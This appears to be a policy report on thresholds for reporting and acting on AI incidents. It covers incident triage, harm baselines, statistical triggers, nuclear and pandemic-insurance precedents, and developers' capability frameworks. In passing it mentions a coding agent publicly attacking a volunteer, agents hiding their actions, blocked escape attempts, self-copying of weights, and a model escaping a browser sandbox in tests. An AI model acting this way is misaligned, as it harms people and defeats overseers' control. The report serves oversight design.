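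1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a single cluster.
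5. Does the harm belong to a recognised category, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a severity scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems?

The researchers applied the scheme to ten incidents, using the evidence that was available at different times. They then changed some of the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see which changes would alter the result.

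| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, create sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Researchers get into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a volunteer who rejected its code | Alert |
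| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| An army uses AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The scheme worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI played an identifiable part, such as the espionage campaign. Asking about causes first had a drawback for the school shooting, as it did for the ricin plot. The assessors excluded the shooting because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger rather than a cause of it, even though OpenAI's own systems had allegedly flagged the user's violent conversations.

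The Grok images and the psychological harm are real versions of incident A. Both scored 3 in several categories but never 4, because the scale's descriptions barely cover distress, dependence or loss of dignity. The scheme has no way of combining scores across categories, but Gomez and colleagues report that both cases passed the severity test once the assessors had grouped many small harms into clusters. They don't explain how a cluster could reach level 4 if no category did. Most likely, the assessors judged the total harm to be severe without relying on the written scale.

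The researchers chose the incidents to cover particular kinds of risk, and they recommend further exercises with a wider range of participants. The test is better evidence that the gaps exist than that the scheme is accurate.

### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in current rules that lead to missed incidents. One is requiring confirmed harm, which excluded the Hugging Face breach from most of California's categories.

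Assessing every incident separately can also miss large harms. At the peak, Grok's users were producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3, so a regulator assessing them one by one would never escalate any. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, requires firms to combine related incidents that have the same root cause. This approach solves part of the problem for AI, but assessors have to know the root cause before they can group incidents, so they still need to do some causal analysis.

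A third pattern is a legal threshold that developers cannot test as written. The EU's AI Act counts infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents. To apply this, a developer would have to list the obligations, decide what infringes each one and find signs of infringement in its own data. California's thresholds are much clearer but leave out moderate harm, such as a breach that causes documented distress to thousands of people. DORA falls in between, and its several measurable limits include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

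The researchers trace these failures to the order in which people build reporting systems. A trigger needs defined categories of harm, and those categories need data that someone collects. Nobody can score an undefined harm, so it can't reach any threshold. The researchers also want scores to reflect who is affected, since a chatbot that encourages a delusion does more damage to a user who already has psychosis. This seems right, but it gives drafters another comparison to make. The researchers acknowledge that severity scales involve value judgements and favour harms that are easy to count.

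### Harm with no starting date

The fourth pattern is applying rules about events to standing conditions, which are continuing harms spread over a large population, with no event that marks their start or end. Distress among chatbot users is the main example, and gradual loss of trust in reliable information may be another. Under an incident rule, such a harm either meets the criteria every day, which makes the trigger meaningless, or never meets them.

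Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm. Banks do something similar with fraud. They expect some losses every month and investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The researchers would introduce such monitoring for AI in three steps:

1. Developers and regulators agree on categories of harm, so that figures from different companies describe the same thing.
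2. Companies measure these harms continuously instead of publishing occasional studies.
3. Regulators set a baseline and decide which departures from it a company must report, such as a sudden jump or a sustained rise.

Suppose a chatbot's developer finds that 0.15% of its users show signs of suicidal planning in a typical week, and it must report to a regulator if the rate stays above 0.18% for four weeks. With 900 million weekly users, the number of people showing these signs would have to rise from 1.35 million a week to more than 1.62 million, and stay there for four weeks, before the developer had to report.

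Such a trigger needs no causal test for individual cases, because comparing the rate with its baseline accounts for the distress that users would have felt anyway. The comparison fails if background distress changes. A recession, for example, could raise distress among users and non-users alike, so the first response to a rise should be an inquiry rather than a restriction on the chatbot.

The proposal also has a weakness that Gomez and colleagues don't discuss. If a chatbot has harmed the same share of its users since launch, that harm is part of the baseline and never sets off the trigger. A limit on the rate itself would cover this case. In one precedent they cite, the Bank of England similarly has financial firms decide in advance how much disruption would be intolerable. But someone would then have to decide how much distress is tolerable, a value judgement that using a baseline seems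 to avoid.

Updating the baseline can also hide a gradual increase. If a regulator compares each year only with the year before and allows increases of up to 20%, a rate that grows by 10% a year never sets off the trigger, even though it is 61% higher after five years. Comparing each year with a fixed reference year as well would prevent this.

### What the developers' figures measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures that could become baselines. OpenAI's, which are the most cited, appear in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Anthropic's appear in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studies conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't their own or act against their values.

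| Developer | What it measured | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users |
| Anthropic | Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
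| Anthropic | Severe potential for distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 conversations |
| Anthropic | Severe potential for distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 conversations |

The two sets of figures can't be compared, because OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted conversations. A person who talks to a chatbot 50 times a week appears once in OpenAI's count but could appear 50 times in Anthropic's.

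OpenAI's percentages describe the condition of its users, not the effect of its product. Gomez and colleagues misreport one of them when they say that 0.07% of users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. OpenAI's 0.07% excludes suicidal ideation, for which it gives a separate, higher figure. The Decoder applies the rates to about 800 million weekly users and gets about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Because some people belong to more than one group, the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 3 million.

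By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At a constant rate of 0.15%, the number of people with signs of suicidal planning would have risen from 1.2 million to 1.35 million. A trigger based on the number of people might fire because of this growth alone, while one based on the rate would not. The right choice depends on the response, since a crisis line needs to know how many people may call, while a regulator deciding whether a model has become more dangerous needs the rate.

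OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change these numbers substantially, because the conversations are so rare. To find most of the real cases, its system also has to flag some people who are not in danger. The company expects to keep refining its definitions, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. A trigger could then fire, or fail to fire, because a definition changed. Running the old and new methods side by side for a few months would show how much of a change in the figures came from the new method.

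In the Anthropic study, a Claude model rated about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It rated what each conversation could lead to, because the researchers usually couldn't see what the user did afterwards. Anthropic also published the much lower rates at which people appeared to have acted on a conversation or adopted its claims. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 9.5% showed disempowerment potential and about 0.6% showed signs that disempowerment had occurred.

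Gomez and colleagues cite the study as evidence that severe cases are rare but increasing. The increase includes moderate as well as severe cases and comes from a different sample, made up of conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know what caused it. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters. Better models also give people fewer basic mistakes to complain about, so other conversations make up a larger share of the sample. A trigger based on this sample would have fired even though no one knew whether the problem had grown.

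User satisfaction would be an even worse indicator. People gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

### Counts that depend on the press

Without data from developers, researchers rely on public databases of AI incidents, which they compile mostly from news stories. In Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, the raw number of incidents combines three things:

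recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm recorded

Suppose use triples, harm per use falls by 40% and the share of harms recorded rises by half. The database then shows 2.7 times as many incidents (3 × 0.6 × 1.5), even though each use has become safer.

Incident databases usually record only a small share of harms. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it with AI, keep a record and tell others. The database's maintainers then have to find the report and accept it as relevant. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six stages, fewer than 2% would reach the database. Shocking failures of American chatbots pass easily, while a credit-scoring system that quietly disadvantages certain neighbourhoods in a non-English-speaking country may never appear.

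The two best-known databases of AI incidents collect and define them differently. The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026. It relies on submissions, which human editors check, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of them. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at the time, which it collects and sorts automatically. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit months after a death can appear as a new incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that the AI Incident Database includes near harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. The people who run such databases also haven't agreed whether a recurring failure, or harm that one model does to many people, counts as one incident or several.

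Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out how often chatbots in the United States had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. The answers for 2024 and 2025 depended heavily on the source.

| Source and unit | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, estimated harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000-fold |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | Almost tenfold |
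| OECD monitor, harms counted after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 4 | Fourfold |
| Estimate from usage data, conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

Almost all of the 5,000-fold increase came from two entries. One was about OpenAI's own statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, so the company's decision to publish data looked like a huge increase in harm. A trigger based on this database would penalize companies for disclosing such data.

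The usage estimate implies that chatbots became safer. Relevant conversations tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, while the share with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%. But these shares draw on OpenAI's tests of deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI says that error rates in such tests don't represent ordinary use. The estimate of millions of bad responses is therefore probably much too high. The direction of the trend is more credible, provided the tests were equally unrepresentative in both years. Even so, after allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% chance that use was growing while harm per use fell.

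For self-driving cars, the number of crashes is fairly reliable but the mileage is not. NHTSA's data show 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the distance driven from an industry association's figures and from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. Their estimates were 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4. If the true figure for 2025 were 108 million miles, the crash rate would not have fallen.

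Combining databases gives more incidents but doesn't remove these problems. Allmendinger and colleagues merged three databases and found 9,001 incidents since 2016, but knew when the harm began for fewer than half. They dated the rest by their database entries, which can shift older harm into a later year. The share of each type of harm also depends on which incidents are counted. Malicious use made up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 they could match with company filings, mainly because many reports of misuse don't name the company behind the AI system. Companies reported just 33 of the matched incidents in their filings, so a regulator can't expect voluntary disclosure to supply the missing information.

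Deliberate attacks are the hardest to count, because attackers don't announce how often they try or whether they used AI. Mengesha and colleagues looked for a trend in AI-enabled breaches at large financial firms but classified it as unknown, because no source separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't. One annual survey recorded a fall from 117 breaches of any kind to 50, which they attributed to chance and to changes in who supplied the data. Breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. A trigger designed to relax safety rules when the survey count fell would have done so when nobody knew whether the danger was growing.

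## Setting thresholds for rare, delayed and irreversible harm

Even with perfect records, a regulator would struggle to use the number of serious AI incidents as a trigger. If only a few happen each year, the total varies by chance, and a real increase in danger can look like bad luck. Some harms also take years to appear, and others are permanent, so a regulator that waits for enough cases may act too late. Health officials and nuclear regulators have partly solved these problems, mostly by tracking something more common than the harm itself or by responding to a single warning.

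### Small counts and chance

Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If events happen at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of exactly k events in a given year is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). Suppose a country averages two serious AI incidents a year, and its regulator investigates whenever a year's total reaches six. Adding up the chances of zero to five incidents gives 98.3%, so the trigger fires in about 1.7% of years even though nothing has changed. That is one false alarm in 60 years.

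If the true rate then doubles to four a year, the total reaches six in only about 21% of years. The trigger would take almost five years to fire on average, and by then there would have been about nine more incidents than at the old rate. Changing the threshold exchanges one kind of mistake for the other:

| Threshold | False alarms (true rate 2 a year) | Chance of firing in a year after the rate doubles |
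|---|---|---|
| 4 incidents | 14% | 57% |
| 5 incidents | 5% | 37% |
| 6 incidents | 1.7% | 21% |
| 7 incidents | 0.5% | 11% |

With a baseline of 200 incidents a year, the difficulty disappears. A threshold of 231 gives roughly the same 1.7% rate of false alarms, and a doubling to 400 is practically certain to trigger it. Even a 20% rise would trigger it in nearly three years out of four. Chance variation grows only with the square root of the count, so it is typically about 1.4 incidents (70%) on a baseline of two, but about 14 (7%) on a baseline of 200.

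Real incidents would be harder to interpret because they aren't fully independent. One faulty update to a popular model could cause several incidents in a month, so high totals would occur by chance more often than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that the regulator knows the baseline. Gomez and colleagues think that too few AI incidents have been recorded so far to establish one, and that developers would probably have to pool their data.

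### Years without a catastrophe

When a harm has never happened, as may be true of the worst ones, statisticians can estimate an upper limit on its rate with the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in n years, its yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out a rate of 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. At that rate, the chance of going ten years without one is e⁻³, or about 5%.

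This doesn't mean that the rate is probably 0.3, and other evidence, such as safety tests, may suggest a much lower figure. But the quiet years can't establish a low figure by themselves, because it would take 300 of them to show that the rate is below one in a hundred. The rule also assumes that the danger stays the same, but ten safe years with weaker models are poor evidence about a model released last month.

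Delay adds to the problem. Suppose a harm appears two years after AI systems cause it, and the number of new cases doubles every year. By the time the regulator counts six cases in a year, the systems have caused 12 more in the following year and 24 in the year after that. Even if the regulator stopped every system that day, those 36 people would still be harmed.

Deaths can't be reversed the way excess spending can, so a trigger that requires a catastrophe can only help prevent the next one. The casualty and dollar thresholds in American state laws have this limitation. Gomez and colleagues assess irreversibility in four layers: whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and repair the effects on society. A theft of model weights can be impossible to contain, since nobody can recall copies that are already circulating.

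### Tests that check after every report

A regulator could check its data more often than once a year, but each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. If it ran a separate test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year. A sequential test avoids this by limiting the total chance of a false alarm, however many times the regulator checks.

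Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, apply such tests to databases in which people report harm from a particular product or system. They want to know whether some group, such as young men, suffers more than its share. The method has four steps:

1. Work out what share of all users belongs to each group.
2. Choose a factor, β, by which a group's share of the reports must exceed its share of users.
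3. Update the evidence about every group after each report.
4. Flag a group when the evidence passes a threshold, which is higher if there are more groups to test.

One version of the test works like gambling. Suppose young men are 10% of users and β is 2, so the test checks whether they file more than 20% of reports. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that each new report will come from a young man. A report from a young man multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If young men file exactly 20% of reports, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.

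In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290. If 29 groups are tested this way, and a group is flagged only when its gambler reaches $290, the chance of ever flagging one wrongly is therefore at most 10%. If young men actually file half the reports, the money typically grows by a fifth with each report and passes $290 after about 31 reports. Dai and colleagues' version also adjusts the size of the bets as reports arrive.

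They tried it on VAERS, the US government's database of suspected vaccine side effects, by replaying reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after Covid vaccination in the order they had arrived. With β at 2, the gambling test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and males aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β at 3, it flagged the older group after 80 reports, on 5 April. These are small numbers for a national vaccination campaign. But the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis because doctors had noticed it in individual patients, so the test showed which groups were at risk but did not discover the side effect.

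A group's large share of reports is evidence of extra harm only if the group doesn't also complain more readily. If a group files 1.75 times as many reports as expected for its size, and at most 1.25 times the average number of reports per case of harm, its true risk is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 divided by 1.25).

In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues combined 2019 data on mortgage applications to three large American lenders with simulated complaints. They looked for groups whose members were unusually likely to be rejected despite having manageable debts. When every rejected applicant complained, the gambling test needed an average of 519 reports to flag a group at β = 1.2, but 9,977 at β = 1.8. When complaint rates varied, the test at β = 1.8 stopped after about 16,400 reports if applicants with healthy finances complained most. It stopped after about 4,600 if those with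 weak finances did, but the group it flagged was less severely harmed.

These tests compare groups with one another, so they would miss a chatbot becoming twice as harmful to everyone, because each group's share of the reports would stay the same. A similar bet can track the total number of incidents. The gambler's money doubles at each incident and shrinks in between at a rate that makes the game fair. Raising an alarm when the money reaches $20 keeps the chance of ever having a false alarm below 5%. If the rate has doubled from two incidents a year to four by the time monitoring starts, this test takes a little over four years to detect the change. If it has doubled from 200 to 400, the test takes about two weeks. Improving the statistics would shorten the delay much less than having more data does.

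A database of reports won't provide this kind of warning unless someone analyses the reports together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out that many reporting systems omit this step and seem to have had little effect beyond the individual reports.

### Near misses

Counting near misses can provide more data. If there are 100 near misses for every serious incident, a baseline of two serious incidents becomes one of 200 near misses. International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, and the Basel II rules for banks treat them as information about risk. Gomez and colleagues, who reviewed the law as of April 2026, found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report near misses in general.

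They give the exposed database at Moltbook, the platform for AI agents, as an example of what such a rule could catch. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which let software log in on someone's behalf. The actual harm rated only 2 or 3 out of 5, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had exploited the weakness.

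Counting near misses is a good substitute for counting disasters only if both have the same causes and the ratio between them stays roughly constant. A factory can halve the number of sprained ankles without making a gas explosion any less likely. Similarly, an AI developer might cut its near misses from 200 to 100 by stopping its agents from making careless permission errors, but do nothing about the rarer case of an agent that hides what it is doing. A regulator that relaxed its rules in response would be mistaken. A blocked escape attempt is also ambiguous, because it shows both that the agent tried to get out and that the safeguard worked.

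Near misses can justify closer attention, but a lack of them is weak evidence of safety, as experience with nuclear power shows. *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), part of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspection manual, reports that unplanned changes in a reactor's power and failures of its safety systems have tracked plant performance well. The NRC considers them early signs of more dangerous events, but it also expects a few significant events to occur with little or no warning.

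### Events that justify a response by themselves

As Gomez and colleagues note, the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require countries to report even a single case of certain highly dangerous diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new kinds of influenza that spread among people. Doctors still have to diagnose the disease, but nobody has to establish a trend, find out where the disease came from, or wait to see how many people die.

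A threshold of one case works for smallpox because the disease has been eradicated, so the baseline is zero. Even if laboratory errors produced one false report every hundred years, the trigger would give a false alarm in only 1% of years. Among AI harms, a model copying its own weights to an outside server resembles smallpox in this respect much more than distress among chatbot users does.

Gomez and colleagues modelled the immediate-escalation step of their scheme on the WHO's list. They argue that escalating before anyone has confirmed harm is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is very likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

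The second condition seems too strict. Suppose a week's pause costs $10 million and would prevent a catastrophe costing $10 billion. The pause is worth its cost, on average, if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, which is far below "very likely". A report costs far less than a pause, so an even smaller chance would justify one. But nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, and almost any odd behaviour might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to disaster. A short list of recognisable events, like the WHO's list of diseases, saves people from making that estimate each time. AI companies' policies often use a model's capabilities as the pre-harm trigger instead.

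### Coloured indicators at nuclear plants

Since 2000, the NRC has used indicators to decide how closely to supervise each nuclear reactor. Core damage, the worst harm it wants to prevent, is so rare that waiting for cases would be useless. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 per reactor per year would take 30,000 years of reactor operation without an accident, which is more than 300 years for the 95 reactors in the American programme.

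The agency therefore watches more common events, such as unplanned scrams (rapid shutdowns of a reactor). Operators report the number of scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, about a year's running, over the past four quarters. The thresholds in this table appear in the NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone*, and the agency's technical manual explains how it chose them.

| Colour | Scrams per 7,000 hours | Basis for the threshold | Response |
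|---|---|---|---|
| **Green** | Up to 3 | About 95% of plants were in this range | Normal inspections |
| **White** | Above 3 | Outside the industry's normal range | Possible extra oversight |
| **Yellow** | Above 6 | Core damage more likely by 1 in 100,000 a year | Specific action by the NRC |
| **Red** | Above 25 | Core damage more likely by 1 in 10,000 a year | Performance unacceptable |

Analysts set the yellow and red thresholds using computer models that calculate how combinations of equipment failures and operator errors could damage the core. They raised the number of scrams in the models and recorded how much the risk increased. AI regulators have no comparable model of how, for example, ten blocked escape attempts change the chance of a successful one. The NRC also lacked a model for some indicators, so it left out the upper thresholds or relied on legal limits and its staff's judgement.

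The Callaway reactor in Missouri, for example, had three unplanned scrams between April and December 2020, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering website. Three would normally be just within the green range, but the reactor had run for fewer hours than usual, which raised its rate. Three scrams in 6,000 hours of operation, for instance, give a rate of 3.5. Early in 2021, the NRC told the owner that it had moved Callaway from the first to the second of its five oversight categories, which meant additional inspections. The indicator counts a scram whatever caused it, and inspectors look into the causes afterwards.

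Small numbers are still a problem with this approach. A reactor that averages one scram a year will exceed three by chance in about 2% of years, and one whose rate has doubled to two will exceed three in only 14% of years. When the NRC tested the original indicators on 17 reactors whose performance it had already rated, the indicators could generally separate the best from the worst but were less useful for those in between. In a separate test of an indicator for radioactive releases, only four of 11 poor performers reached white.

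The indicators also can't cover every way a plant might fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaks had badly corroded the reactor vessel's lid. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, concluded that the NRC's oversight hadn't produced accurate information about the plant. Inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion but hadn't recognised what they meant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response* recounts that the NRC rated Davis-Besse one of the country's best performers on the same day in April 2002 that it reported how dangerous the corrosion had been. The Union is a frequent critic of the NRC, but the NRC also acknowledges in its manual that some plants performed poorly because of design or other problems for which it had no valid indicator.

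Warnings have since become uncommon. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that there were 86% fewer indicators worse than green per year, on average, in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* notes that 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top category for 2025. In March 2026, the NRC voted to reduce routine inspections. Together with related changes, this will cut inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

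The NRC has other evidence that plants have improved. The yearly number of accident precursors (events or faults that could have led to core damage) has fallen by about 60% in 25 years. Still, the decision to inspect less rests on the assumption that fewer minor events mean a lower risk of a major one, and Davis-Besse is a reason to be cautious about it.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

A threshold can also be too demanding even when events are plentiful and the harm is easy to count. The Ebola outbreak of 2013–2016 in West Africa killed at least 11,300 people (Strohecker, 2020, *Coronavirus spread triggers World Bank pandemic bond payout*). Afterwards, the World Bank wanted money to reach poor countries quickly in the next epidemic, so in July 2017 it arranged up to $425 million of insurance through bonds and similar contracts called swaps. Investors received regular payments, but if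 an outbreak met preset conditions, they would lose some or all of their money and the Bank would pass it on to those countries.

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- at least 250 cases in total
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
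- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in the number of cases in eligible countries

The payment was automatic because nobody had to show that the virus had caused a particular country's losses, but the waiting period ruled out help during the first 12 weeks. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) contrasts the terms with a 2017 speech in which Jim Yong Kim, then the World Bank's president, said that cash would go out at the first case of Ebola. The triggers, set out in a 386-page prospectus, were a compromise between investors, who wanted to keep receiving payments, and the Bank, which wanted to help countries in need.

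The World Health Organization called Covid a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Covid met the last condition, growth, on 31 March, according to the trade publication Artemis. AIR Worldwide, the firm responsible for the calculation, didn't confirm this until 16 April because each week's calculation also needed data from the following week. The first $63.34 million arrived on 24 April, according to the World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)*, and three days later the Bank allocated the money among 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. They had received all of it by 30 September.

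The total payout was $195.84 million, less than half of the $425 million, because most of the insurance was for other diseases. The Bank had sold the insurance in two classes: the riskier $150 million class, which paid out in full, and a $275 million class that covered coronaviruses for only 16.67% of its value, or $45.84 million.

The World Bank argues that the money came early for the countries it was meant to help. Its *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020) says that the poorest countries had only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's total, when the outbreak met all the conditions. That implies about 750,000 cases worldwide, so the figure probably dates from the end of March. By 24 April, when the first money arrived, the poorest countries had 35,195 cases, more than seven times as many. Although the delay was short for international aid, it was long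 for a disease spreading that fast.

The bonds were not a bad deal for the donor countries. They had paid $107.2 million in premiums, and Meenan notes in *The future of pandemic financing* that the payout exceeded the public money invested in the scheme. But the Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

The larger problem was basis risk, the gap between the index that determines a payment and the loss that the payment is supposed to cover. A coronavirus could have killed thousands of people in one country without meeting the condition on international spread. The insurance paid nothing for the Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019. The same programme provided $61.4 million for those outbreaks from a separate cash fund, whose donors could approve grants without waiting for the index. Basis risk also includes the chance that an index triggers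 a payment to someone who has lost little.

An outcome-based fund for AI harm would face the same choice. If it paid every hospital in a region whenever ten of them lost their records for more than an hour, the money could arrive within days. But a hospital with a week-long outage would get nothing if it were the only one affected, and a hospital that had been working normally might be paid. Assessing each hospital's actual losses would remove most of this error, but it would also remove the speed that made the index attractive.

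## What makes AI companies restrict or pause their own models

The World Bank's insurance could pay out only after hundreds of people had died. Large AI developers' safety policies are meant to work earlier, by restricting models based on what they could do. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work mostly because of what their models had already done, and few of those decisions followed from a rule written in advance.

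### If-then commitments

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who has since worked on Anthropic's policy, called these promises if-then commitments. The company promises that if a model can do a particular dangerous thing, the company will put certain safeguards in place before going further. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help amateurs build weapons can still agree on what to do if it does, and nobody has to pay for the safeguards until a model makes them necessary.

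Four companies' policies show the main types of trigger: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025).

| | What staff assess | Assumed route to harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Skill in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research | A malicious user gets the model's help, or the model acts on its own | Safeguards before release at the High level, and during development at the Critical level |
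| **Anthropic** | Ability to help make weapons or automate research, and opportunity for sabotage | Misuse, stolen weights, sabotage or runaway progress | Planned safeguards and published risk reports, with delays promised only in some competitive situations |
| **Google DeepMind** | How close a model is to a "critical capability level" | The model has the minimum ability it would need to contribute to severe harm | Tighter security and stronger safeguards |
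| **Meta** | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a listed attack | A scenario worked out backwards from a catastrophe | Keep the model unreleased or stop developing it |

Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected computers. The higher level, Critical, is for models that create a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

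To rate a model, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset scores and can ask experts to investigate further. It tests versions that rarely refuse requests, because an attacker would try to get round refusals. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the evidence, and the company's leaders make the final decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this process for Astra, the first model the company rated Critical. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 more recent flaws, during which Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser.

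Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends on how people use a model as well as on its abilities, since a model with no access to anything important has little to sabotage. Until February 2026, the company's policy included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3 of the policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify them.

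Meta describes its approach as led by outcomes. Its staff start with a catastrophe, such as an epidemic caused by an engineered virus, and work out which attacks could lead to it and what help an attacker would need. The trigger itself is cause-based, because it depends on whether a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, and no catastrophe has to occur. This test is stricter than most causal tests, since a model doesn't meet it if attackers could use another one instead.

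### Dangers that a capability threshold can miss

A capability threshold can trigger a restriction or pause before anyone is harmed, but someone first needs a theory of how the harm would happen. A nuclear regulator can count emergency shutdowns without knowing why they happened, but an AI company has no reason to test a model's knowledge of virology unless someone has already thought of how that knowledge could kill people.

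OpenAI makes this requirement explicit. It sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria:

1. There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. People couldn't cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
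5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

Distress among chatbot users probably fails the fifth criterion, because it builds gradually and people can often recover. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the company planned to handle it through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models. Leaving out a danger is reasonable if another rule covers it, but the capability tests then provide no warning of it.

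The third criterion is far above California's legal thresholds, which start at $1 billion. OpenAI covers legal duties in a separate document, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), and Anthropic also keeps its compliance with such laws separate from its scaling policy.

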